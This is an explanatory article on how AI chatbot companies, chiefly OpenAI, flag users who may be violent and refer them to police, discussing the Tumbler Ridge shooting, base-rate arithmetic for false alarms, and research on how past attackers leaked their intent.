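# Base rates and false alarms when AI systems flag users as threats

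## How a chatbot conversation reaches the police

Companies that run AI chatbots scan what their users type for signs that someone may be about to hurt other people. Software marks some conversations for employees to read (a flag), and occasionally the company reports a user to the police without being asked (a referral). Much of the public record on how flags lead to referrals concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a user whom it flagged, reviewed and decided not to refer.

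### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. Six of the eight people she killed were children, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Police counted about 25 others injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

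Eight months earlier, over several days in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that The Decoder summarised. An automated system detected her account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) quotes a complaint in which the plaintiff says the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". Staff then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's usage rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her account for breaking the rules but did not contact the police.

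OpenAI gave its explanation in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. A spokesperson quoted by The Decoder described the threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The two tests differ slightly, because a person can be dangerous without having described a plan to a chatbot. A reviewer who looks for planning will tend to miss someone who writes about shootings for days but names no place or date.

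OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria to allow for users who may be close to carrying out an attack even though they never mention its target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

That is easy to say now that everyone knows the account's owner was a killer. Estimating how many other accounts would meet the looser criteria is much harder, and O'Leary gives no figure. She places the work with experts "several months" before her letter, which puts it after the June ban and probably before the attack. If so, OpenAI may already have had the new criteria while Van Rootselaar was still using ChatGPT. But the criteria apply only to cases that somebody reviews under them, and O'Leary doesn't mention OpenAI going back over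 accounts it had banned under the old ones.

Van Rootselaar had by then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary does not say whether that account was ever flagged for violent content. She committed OpenAI to better detection of returning users, with priority for the highest-risk ones.

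Who made the decision in June 2025 is in dispute. Retellings of the Wall Street Journal's report differ: Fortune (2026) says a group of a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, while The Decoder says employees discussed it and management decided. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but was overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that political or public relations factors played a role. In the passages Bond quotes, Kwon neither confirms nor denies that the investigators recommended calling the police.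 That allegation matters more than the one about Lehane for determining whether the criteria failed or somebody overruled the reviewers.

More evidence is coming. Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, thirty more people who had been at the school filed complaints in September, and the government of British Columbia is also suing. Altman wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had relied in part on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages except in emergencies. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act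 applies to ChatGPT. The RCMP's investigation is still open.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is running a separate investigation and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The logs should let outsiders read much of what the reviewers read in June 2025. Outsiders will need internal documents, like those the commissioner ordered, to learn how the reviewers interpreted what they read and who reported to whom.

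### From a message to a referral

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), posted on 28 April, describes the route a conversation can take to the police. The first stage is ChatGPT's own response, which involves no person other than the user. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, but to still answer people who ask about violence for historical, factual or preventive reasons. If a user seems distressed, ChatGPT suggests crisis lines and encourages them to turn to someone they trust. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 30 October that ChatGPT would also become able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting another person.

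Separate software looks for misuse across the whole service. OpenAI lists classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threatening and harmless; reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer; hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material; and blocklists. These tools analyze how an account behaves as well as what its owner writes. No employee has read anything at this point, but someone at OpenAI has already decided how suspicious a conversation has to look before the software flags it. A cut-off that is too low overwhelms reviewers with harmless material, while one that is too high keeps some dangerous users from coming to their attention. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would reassess these cut-offs periodically but did not say what they are. OpenAI does not say in the April post how many conversations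 its software flags.

A flagged conversation goes to a human reviewer. According to OpenAI, reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to information about the user. They can see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They need this context because a detector may flag a violent sentence without being able to tell whether the user is writing fiction or has a grudge. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, conclude that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for closer examination. If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal against the ban, but OpenAI describes no appeal against a referral and does not say whether users ever learn that they have been referred.

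How well this stage works depends partly on how many people do it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. If that is right, some cases will be missed because the relevant conversation is still waiting for review, regardless of where the threshold is set.

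Only a limited number of cases go on to an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the overall level of risk against what OpenAI calls structured criteria, presumably a fixed list of questions. They can also consult the mental health and behavioural experts. If the investigators conclude that the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Neither the letter nor the April post lists the criteria or defines "imminent", although the decision to notify the police depends heavily on how that word is interpreted. Van Rootselaar's account came up for review in June 2025, eight months before she killed anyone, so a strict requirement of imminence would not have covered her then. This suggests that the company now reads the word more loosely than it did.

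OpenAI has also changed the wording of its commitment. In an earlier public account, which appeared amid news coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut, reviewers *could* report someone they judged an imminent threat, according to Gizmodo's summary. The April post says that when the test is met, "we notify law enforcement". The best available account of who decides comes from Kwon, who says that the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department both report to him. Together they set the standards for referrals and apply them to cases, so the final decision is made inside the company. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that works to identify AI risks, complained to Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are the people who make money from them.

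At every stage, from the software to the legal department, OpenAI works from what the user has typed and done on ChatGPT. It mentions no access to police files, medical records or gun licences, and its staff cannot visit the user. O'Leary said the June 2025 decision rested on "what we could see at that time", which is self-serving but accurately describes the limits any such reviewer faces. The police may be able to find out whether a person owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour, but they know only what the company sends them about the conversations.

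Rijo describes a case in Brazil, citing a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so the details are third-hand. OpenAI gave information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police then arrested a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo. They accuse him of planning to kill his son, aged eight, and to attack officers, and say he talked about this with ChatGPT for two months. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A court would want those replies, because a violent sentence reads differently if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story or tried to talk the user out of violence.

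That referral also took an indirect route. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers asked OpenAI for a shorter one, and O'Leary agreed to set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police so that information about a possible attack would reach them quickly.

OpenAI may also notify people other than the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notice if the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, though the parents cannot read the conversations. In April OpenAI was planning a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, who could be notified if the user might need support. Both features are meant for users in distress, so a user who calmly describes an attack might not trigger either.

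### When the police ask first

Authorities also get information about ChatGPT users by requesting it from OpenAI. In these cases, the police already have a suspect or an investigation and are looking for evidence. OpenAI's judgment about who is dangerous plays little part. The company checks whether the request is lawful, then supplies the data or refuses.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* divides these requests into three types. Between January and June 2026, the company received 620 requests for data other than the content of conversations, 146 for content, and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months it received 224, 75 and 10, so the numbers roughly doubled or tripled. In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests and 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the 10 emergency requests.

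These figures do not include referrals, though they are easily mistaken for them. A news report that the police obtained someone's ChatGPT history does not by itself show whether OpenAI or a detective first spotted the person. The distinction matters for false alarms because a request usually follows suspicion that arose outside the chat, whereas a referral may rest on the chat alone. Referrals are also no longer rare compared with requests. Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 of them in the third quarter of 2026. A referral can also lead to a request, if the police come back with a formal demand for the rest of the conversations.

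### Counting right and wrong decisions

Any screen for rare events makes two kinds of mistake, and a few terms from medical testing help distinguish them. The base rate here is the share of a population that will carry out serious violence within a stated period. A false alarm is a flag or referral of someone who would not have carried out violence. A missed case is someone the company did not flag, or did not refer, who goes on to attack.

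The other terms describe how well the screen performs. Sensitivity is the share of future attackers it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless people it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are future attackers.

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and ten of them will carry out serious violence in the next year. Software screens every user and flags eight of those ten, along with one in every hundred of the others.

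| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 98,990 | 98,992 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The base rate is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. Sensitivity is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and specificity is 98,990 out of 99,990, or 99%. Although both are high, the positive predictive value is only 8 out of 1,008, so one flagged person in 126 is a real case and the other 125 are false alarms. Mass attacks have a far lower base rate than the one in this example, so Bayes' theorem, which relates these quantities, gives a correspondingly lower positive predictive value for them.

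The table covers only the flagging stage. Human review is a second screen, applied to the 1,008 people in the top row, and it has its own sensitivity and specificity. If reviewers dismiss 950 of the harmless users, those people remain false alarms as flags but never become false alarms as referrals. Reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag, as they did with Van Rootselaar. The software caught her first account, so she counts as a success for flagging but a missed case for referral. Anyone who quotes an error rate for a system like OpenAI's has to say which stage it describes.

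It is also hard to establish that a flagged user "would not have" attacked. If the police visit a man after a referral and he never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless all along, or the visit may have stopped him. The farmer in Espírito Santo has not attacked his son, but that doesn't show which column of the table he belongs in. The same is true of most people in cases that a company refers and the police act on. Missed cases are easier to recognise because there is a crime, although someone still has to connect the attacker with an account.

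Threat assessment is the practice by which specialists in police forces, schools and workplaces deal with people who worry others. Statistical screening estimates what share of the people who write a certain kind of message will attack, whereas threat assessors ask whether one particular person is moving towards violence and what would stop it. They check whether his grievance has become a plan, and whether he has acquired a weapon or begun to visit the place he talks about. They also look for ways to reduce the risk, such as a brother he listens to, a doctor he has stopped seeing, or a gun that someone could take out of the house. They act on what they find and reassess some weeks later, since the risk changes with the person's life. If the outcome is good, nothing happens, so the case would look like a false alarm in the table.

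OpenAI's process combines elements of screening and threat assessment. The flags come from a screen, and the later investigation, with its experts and structured criteria, looks more like an assessment. But the company can do very little to manage a threat. It can refuse to help, suggest a helpline, close an account or call someone who can do more. Closing the account also has a drawback for an assessor, because it removes the main thing the company could have kept watching. OpenAI did not knowingly look at Van Rootselaar's new conversations between the ban in June 2025 and the attack.

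## Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Mass attackers are about a thousand times rarer than the violent users in the example of 100,000 people, where 125 of every 126 flags were already false alarms. The easiest way to calculate how much worse this makes the result is to use Bayes' theorem with odds instead of percentages.

### Odds before and after a test

Odds compare the number of cases in which something is true with the number in which it is not, so a 5% chance is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears among real cases than among harmless people. For a flag, it is the sensitivity divided by the share of harmless people whom the software flags. Bayes' theorem is then a single multiplication:

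odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives a medical example. A patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. A CT scan detects 85% of such fractures but also gives a positive result for 25% of intact bones, so its likelihood ratio is 85/25, or 3.4. A positive scan turns the odds of a fracture from 1 to 19 into 3.4 to 19, a chance of about 15%, so the bone is probably intact. Many surgeons in the study gave too little weight to base rates in cases like this.

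Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, argued that the rarity of suicide limits how well anyone can predict it, and that the same limits apply to any other infrequent behaviour. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, brought the base-rate problem into psychological testing generally. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had noticed that colleagues confused a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. Someone making that mistake with an AI system that flags threats would hear that it catches 90% of attackers and conclude that 90% of the people it flags are attackers.

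Meehl and Rosen also required an efficient test to produce more correct decisions than people could make from the base rate alone.

### Screening 1.2 billion people

Suppose software screens 1.2 billion users, the weekly figure that OpenAI gave in September 2026. Suppose also that 100 of them will carry out a mass attack in the next year, and that the software flags 90% of those attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. These last three numbers are assumptions, and OpenAI publishes no figures that could replace them. Its transparency page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, but gives no count of conversations flagged for violence.

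The software catches 90 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the other users, about 1.2 million people. The positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,200,090, or about 0.0075%, so roughly one flagged person in 13,300 is an attacker.

Before a flag, the odds that a person is an attacker are 1 to 12 million. The system flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, so a flag multiplies those odds by 900 (the likelihood ratio), raising them to about 1 to 13,300. The flag is strong evidence, but the person was extremely unlikely to be an attacker to begin with.

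This screen fails badly by Meehl and Rosen's standard. A company that called every user harmless would be wrong 100 times a year, while the software is wrong about 1.2 million times. But that standard treats all mistakes as equal, and few people would think an unnecessary look at a chat log is as bad as a missed massacre. Setting a threshold therefore requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is.

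Suppose the company wants one referral in ten to be a real attacker, which means odds of 1 to 9. The starting odds are 1 to 12 million, so reaching that target takes a likelihood ratio of 12 million divided by 9, or about 1.3 million. A single screen that caught 90% of attackers could reach this only if it flagged no more than one harmless person in 1.5 million.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives the general formula. For a share *p* of flags to be correct when the base rate is *b*, the likelihood ratio must be at least

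[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*]

The bound holds for both neural networks and human judgment. Pollanen writes about the tools that US courts use to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. If 3% of defendants would be re-arrested for violence, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be right, and Pollanen puts existing tools between 2 and 6. A higher ratio is possible, but it doesn't ensure that a model catches most cases. *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible*, by the psychologist Stuart Ritchie in Education Next, describes a model built on Chicago police data that picked out 0.02% of the population, who made up 1.9% of shooting victims. Its likelihood ratio was about 95, but it missed 98% of the victims. It was also predicting who would be shot, and being shot is much more common than committing a mass attack.

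### How much further reviews add

A company can check a flagged user in several stages before referring them. The odds after the software's flag become the starting odds for the employee who reads the conversation, and the odds after that review become the starting odds for an investigation. The software multiplies the odds by 900, so the review and investigation together have to supply the remaining factor of about 1,500.

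If the employee forwards 90% of the attackers and 1% of the harmless people, and the investigators are equally accurate with the people forwarded to them, each review has a likelihood ratio of 90.

| Stage | Attackers left | Harmless people left | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1.2 billion | 0.000008% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 1.2 million | 0.0075% |
| Passed on by an employee | 81 | 12,000 | 0.67% |
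| Referred after investigation | 73 | 120 | 38% |

On these figures the process works well. More than a third of the referrals are of real attackers, and it catches 73 attackers out of 100. Employees have to read about 3,300 flagged conversations a day even if each person is flagged only once a year, which is expensive, but a large company could afford it.

The table is too optimistic because it assumes that the investigators' mistakes are unrelated to the employee's. The 12,000 harmless people who reach the investigators are there because the software and the employee both mistook their writing for an attacker's. If the investigators mostly read the same conversations, they will make many of the same mistakes. Suppose they pass on 95% of the remaining attackers but also half of the harmless people. The company would then refer 77 attackers and 6,000 harmless people, so only 1.3% of the people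 it referred would be attackers. The investigation's likelihood ratio would drop from 90 to 1.9, even though the investigators may be no less skilled.

A careful second reading can still help. An expert may notice that a supposed plan is copied from a film, or that the user keeps returning to one real classmate. But if a harmless user and an attacker have typed indistinguishable things, rereading their conversations won't show which one is the attacker.

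Rescaling a system's risk scores does not help it tell attackers from other users, as long as people stay in the same order. Pollanen proves that such rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio at every cut-off unchanged. It may still be worth doing for other reasons, since it can make a stated risk of 10% correspond to something that happens 10% of the time.

Counting many small signs has a similar weakness. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people, and about 270,000 among 1.2 billion users.

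That calculation treats the attributes as independent, but in a chat log they won't be. A crime novelist who asks about rifles will probably also ask about police response times, wounds and motives. Pollanen shows that correlated observations are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For example, a year of daily observations with a correlation time of ten days is equivalent to about 18 independent observations. So days of conversation about shootings, like Van Rootselaar's in June 2025, are weaker evidence than the same number of independent messages would be, though stronger than a single message.

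Information from outside the conversation is much more useful than the conversation itself. A recent gun purchase, or a brother who is already afraid of him, would distinguish a user from most novelists. But a company that sees only the chats and requires a high probability before referring anyone may never reach that threshold, because the evidence it needs would only turn up after the referral.

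OpenAI refers far fewer users than in either version of this example. Rijo reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which at the same pace would be about 800 a year. If there are 100 future mass attackers among the users, only one in eight referrals would be of a future mass attacker even if OpenAI referred all 100. The share would be 10% if the 800 referrals included 80 of the attackers, and 1% if they included eight. So OpenAI is already extremely selective, and outsiders most need to know how many of the year's attackers it referred.

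### What counts as being right

OpenAI's referrals also cover violence other than mass attacks, such as the Brazilian farmer's alleged plan to kill his son. Whether most referrals are false alarms depends heavily on which kinds of violence one counts, because some are tens of thousands of times more common than others.

COMPAS is a risk tool used on US defendants. Pollanen calculates that in Broward County, Florida, it gave a high-risk label to 39.6% of the defendants who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Under the broad definition of violence used, 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently, and 47% of the high-risk labels were correct. If a narrower definition covered only 3% of defendants, the same likelihood ratio would make only 12% of the labels correct.

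For mass attacks, the FBI counted 34 active shooter incidents in the United States in 2025, up from 24 in 2024 but below the five-year average of 43, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). A lone male carried out each one, according to Radio Big Boy's *FBI Reports 42% Rise in Active Shooter Incidents in 2025* (2026), so there were 34 attackers, or about one for every 8.4 million US residents aged 12 or over. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would include 143 attackers. The assumed 100 is therefore at least the right order of magnitude for the US, although most of those users must live elsewhere.

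The FBI's count covers only attacks with firearms and excludes gang and domestic shootings, among others. Riedman points out in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* that it also omits the worst school shooting of that year, the August attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis. Because existing sources differ so much, Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues (2026) have started an annual count with a consistent definition in *Mass Public Shootings in America—2025*. The choice of count could change the rate several times over, but even if there were ten times as many attackers, more than 99.8% of the software's flags would be wrong.

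Homicide is far more common. The US rate was 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024, according to News From The States. Aggravated assault is more common still. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports a rate of 4.7 per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, or 470 per 100,000, from a national victim survey that includes threats and attempts. Police records, which miss unreported crimes, give a lower rate of 263.7 per 100,000, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from Crime Known to Law Enforcement, 2024* (2026).

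The table below applies the software's likelihood ratio of 900 to each rate. It counts a different attacker for each victim, which is not quite accurate because one person may attack several people, and several people may attack the same victim.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate, about one person in | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Active shooter attack (US, 2025) | 8.4 million | 0.011% |
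| Credible plan for a mass attack (assumed) | 120,000 | 0.74% |
| Homicide (US, 2024) | 19,600 | 4.4% |
| Aggravated assault, police records (US, 2024) | 380 | 70% |
| Aggravated assault, victim survey (US, 2024) | 210 | 81% |

By this calculation, software that is almost always wrong about mass attacks would usually be right about serious assaults. But it is unlikely that any software could detect 90% of future assailants from their chats. A man who hits someone with a bottle outside a bar in October probably didn't tell ChatGPT about it in June, because he hadn't planned it. If the software caught only 9% of assailants and still flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the share of flagged users who would commit a serious assault, based on the victim survey, would fall from 81% to 30%. A company could also make its referrals look accurate by counting any later assault as a success, even if it had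 told the police to expect a school shooting.

A credible plan is closer to what OpenAI says it looks for. Nobody publishes a rate for such plans, so the table uses an assumed ratio of 100 people with a credible plan for every one who attacks, or 10,000 among the 1.2 billion users. Suppose an employee then reviews the flags with the same accuracy as before. The employee passes on 8,100 people with a credible plan and 12,000 without one. These decisions are right in 40% of cases if the goal is to find credible plans, but in at most 0.4% if the goal is to predict attacks, because no more than 81 of these people will attack anyone.

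Investigators can check a plan now, for example by finding out whether the user has a weapon and knows the building. A plan may also be a better reason to act than a prediction, since most people would want the police to look into a workable plan for a school shooting even if the planner would probably have given it up. But if the company refers people for having plans, it should say so rather than claim to predict attacks.

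### Choosing the comparison group

The base rate also depends on which group we compare a user with. The rate of one mass attacker in 12 million applies to all users, and it seems wrong for someone who has spent several days describing shootings.

Ritchie argues in Education Next that screening every pupil is hopeless, but that a school can avoid the base-rate problem by waiting until somebody makes a threat, which leaves a much smaller group of possible attackers. This is partly right. A threat is evidence with a likelihood ratio, and a school that starts with pupils who have made threats has already applied that ratio. These pupils are more likely to be attackers than pupils in general, but how much more likely depends on how often people who make threats carry them out. The school will also miss any attacker who never makes a threat, or whose threat nobody reports.

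A reviewer can easily count the same evidence twice, for example by starting with the base rate for people who write about shootings and then treating the user's writing about shootings as further grounds for alarm. Only details that distinguish the user from others in that group should raise the odds further.

Harmless people in some groups also look dangerous more often than those in others. Pollanen uses invented numbers to compare two groups with the same 3% base rate of violence and the same sensitivity of 62.4%. Harmless people in the first group have each risk marker 15% of the time, while heavier policing has raised that to 35% in the second. The false positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 64% to 11%. AI systems probably also flag harmless users more often when they are horror writers or people who survived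 a shooting and want to talk about it. A system with a specificity of 99.9% across all users could have a much lower specificity for these groups.

### When a low percentage is acceptable

Flagging can still be useful. The software in the example narrows 1.2 billion people down to 1.2 million while keeping 90 of the 100 attackers. If a flag leads only to an employee reading part of a conversation, it may be tolerable that only one in 13,300 flags is correct. At that rate, it would be absurd to send armed police to someone's home because of a flag.

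Even a flag does some harm, since a stranger reads things that the user thought were private. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that mass screening of travellers is bound to produce many false positives even when extremely accurate, and that these violate people's privacy and other rights. These harms are a good reason to limit what follows from a flag. Pollanen's argument is also about high-confidence decisions such as detention, and does not rule out using predictions for measures that leave people free.

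Prevented attacks are a harder problem. If a flag leads someone to stop an attack, a count of later attacks will record that flag as a false alarm. Pollanen considers the equivalent objection about defendants whom courts detain, and replies that detention prevents too little violence to vindicate the tools. One study found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point, and even doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would lower the required likelihood ratio from 32 to about 16. But borderline defendants are a poor guide to people planning mass attacks, among whom intervention might prevent a large share of the violence.

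Suppose that police, families and friends stop nine would-be attackers for every one who succeeds, so that 1,000 users would attack if nobody intervened. Almost all flags would still be false, with one in 1,300 correct instead of one in 13,300. But the share of correct referrals would rise substantially, from 38% to 86% if the reviews are independent, and from 1.3% to 11% if the investigators mostly reread the same text.

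If a referral system seems to produce mostly false alarms, a company could defend it by pointing to the attacks it prevented, but the company would need some evidence of how many there were. According to WaterISAC, the FBI's 2025 report has a new section on potentially averted shootings, with several examples in which tips probably stopped an attack. These examples show that tips can work, but not how many other tips led the police to someone who was never going to attack.

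## What studies of past attackers found

Screening can only catch attackers who give some sign of what they are about to do. To find out how many do, researchers have worked backwards from known attacks through police files, diaries and interviews. Most of the attackers they studied had planned for some time. Depending on the study, between about half and four fifths had also disclosed their intent to attack to someone other than the target, which specialists call leakage.

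### Assassins and school shooters

The US Secret Service began this kind of research by studying assassins. In its Exceptional Case Study Project, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked a public figure in the United States or come dangerously close to doing so. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, report that 63% of them had made some kind of threat about the target, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues. But none of the 43 who attacked had threatened the target directly. About six of the 40 who only came close had done so, which is 7% of the whole group.

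All six must have been among the 40 who never attacked, possibly because a direct threat puts guards on alert and makes an attack harder to carry out. A screen that looked only for direct threats would have missed all 43 attackers.

The Secret Service then studied 37 school shootings. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning the shooting, and in 59% more than one person knew. In 93% of cases the attacker had done something beforehand that disturbed other people, but these acts ranged from getting a gun to writing a poem about killing. A dark poem is much weaker evidence of a threat than friends' knowledge of a plan.

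A second school study covered 41 attacks between 2008 and 2017, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service Releases New Research On School Violence* (2019). The agency has also studied school plots that failed. Lina Alathari, who runs its National Threat Assessment Center, says in *How Secret Service National Threat Assessment Center research helps prevent targeted violence* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) that someone came forward with information in every case. This is partly because a plot that nobody reports either becomes an attack or fades away without researchers hearing of it.

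The agency later studied attacks in other public places. SDM's *U.S. Secret Services National Threat Assessment Center Releases Report* (2023) summarises a study of 173 attacks by 180 people between 2016 and 2020, most of whom had worried family, friends, colleagues or others beforehand. In April 2025, the agency published a case study of the church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, and its connection with domestic violence (U.S. Secret Service, 2025).

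### The FBI's 63 active shooters

The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) is more detailed. It started from 160 shootings between 2000 and 2013, left out spontaneous ones, such as fights that escalated, and kept the 63 for which police files had enough information about the attacker's earlier life. Two researchers separately answered 104 questions about each case, and a third read the file and helped settle disagreements. These 63 cases had more deaths on average than the others and more often took place in a school or house of worship. The study's percentages therefore describe planned and well-investigated attacks rather than active shootings in general.

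All 63 cases showed some evidence of planning. The researchers could estimate how long the planning lasted in only 34 cases, and in 26 of those (77%) it lasted a week or more. Only 10% of the shooters had studied the site of the attack, and 14% had approached or watched the target, probably because 73% already had a connection with the site, often as a pupil or employee. This matters for anyone screening chats, because a boy who plans to attack his own school doesn't need to ask when the corridors are full.

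Thirty-five of the 63 shooters (56%) leaked their intent: seven of the eight under 18 and 28 of the 55 adults. Forty had a particular target, and 22 of those threatened or confronted the target beforehand, nearly always in person. Only three did so in writing or electronically. Direct threats were much more common than among the assassins, partly because Silver and colleagues also counted intimidating confrontations, and probably also because many of these shooters knew their targets.

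The shooters had shown an average of 4.7 behaviours each that worried people around them. In 41% of cases somebody had reported such behaviour to the police, but no bystander had reported the leakage.

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) gives the best breakdown of what shooters said and to whom. It uses public records on 170 people who carried out US mass shootings with at least four deaths between 1966 and 2019. Seventy-nine (46.5%) had communicated their intent to do harm beforehand. Fifteen told a colleague or boss, 15 a friend, neighbour or classmate, 14 a wife or girlfriend, six a close relative, five a bartender or waitress, three a mental health professional and two the police. The rest told teachers or other people.

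Of the 79, 35 spoke of a shooting and the other 44 talked about violence in general. So about one mass shooter in five had told anyone about a shooting, as far as public records show. This finding supports OpenAI's decision to stop relying on users to state a target, means and time. It also makes the company's task harder, because general talk of violence is much more common than talk of a planned massacre.

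Researchers disagree about why attackers leak. Peterson and colleagues found that leakage was associated with earlier counselling and suicidal thoughts, but not with a wish for fame, so they interpreted it as a cry for help. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) examined 319 people who carried out domestic terrorist attacks in the US between 2001 and 2020. It found that fame-seekers were about three times as likely as the others to leak explicitly, and people obsessed with mass violence about seven times as likely. The two samples differ, and Hagy excluded Islamist attackers. She also filled in missing data with the most common answer to each question, and even her narrow definition of leakage includes livestreaming an attack, which comes too late to prevent it.

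### Making a threat and posing one

Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999), in *Threat Assessment*, explain that the Secret Service's work on assassins led it to distinguish making a threat from posing one. A person makes a threat by saying he will hurt someone, and poses one by moving towards doing it. Many people who make threats never take steps to carry them out, and some of the most dangerous people never threaten anyone.

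Suppose one ChatGPT user writes that he could strangle his landlord, then asks for help with a complaint to the housing authority. Another writes nothing angry but asks how to find out which evenings his landlord is home alone and how long the police take to reach that street. Software that looks for violent language would flag the first user, though the second should worry a reviewer much more.

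According to SAN's *The Secret Service has a new problem* (2026), the Secret Service had reported 10,000 threat cases against government officials so far that year, 40% more than in the same period of 2025. By comparison, SAN counts at least three assassination attempts on President Trump since 2024.

To decide who poses a threat, assessors use the idea of a pathway to violence, which treats an attack as the last step of a process. A person forms the idea, researches it, makes a plan, obtains the means and then acts. Borum and colleagues write that targeted attacks are "neither impulsive nor spontaneous". Assessors therefore look for progress along that path rather than a resemblance to earlier attackers.

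Resemblance to past attackers has been a poor way to identify new ones. *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* (Reddy, Borum and colleagues, 2001) notes that in 1975 the accepted profile of a presidential assassin was a slight, unemployed, foreign-born male loner between 20 and 40. Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford that year, was a stocky American accountant in her mid-forties with a son. Most people who did fit the profile never shot at anyone.

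Researchers worked out the pathway by studying people who went on to attack. Others presumably start along it and turn back, but attackers' files don't show how many.

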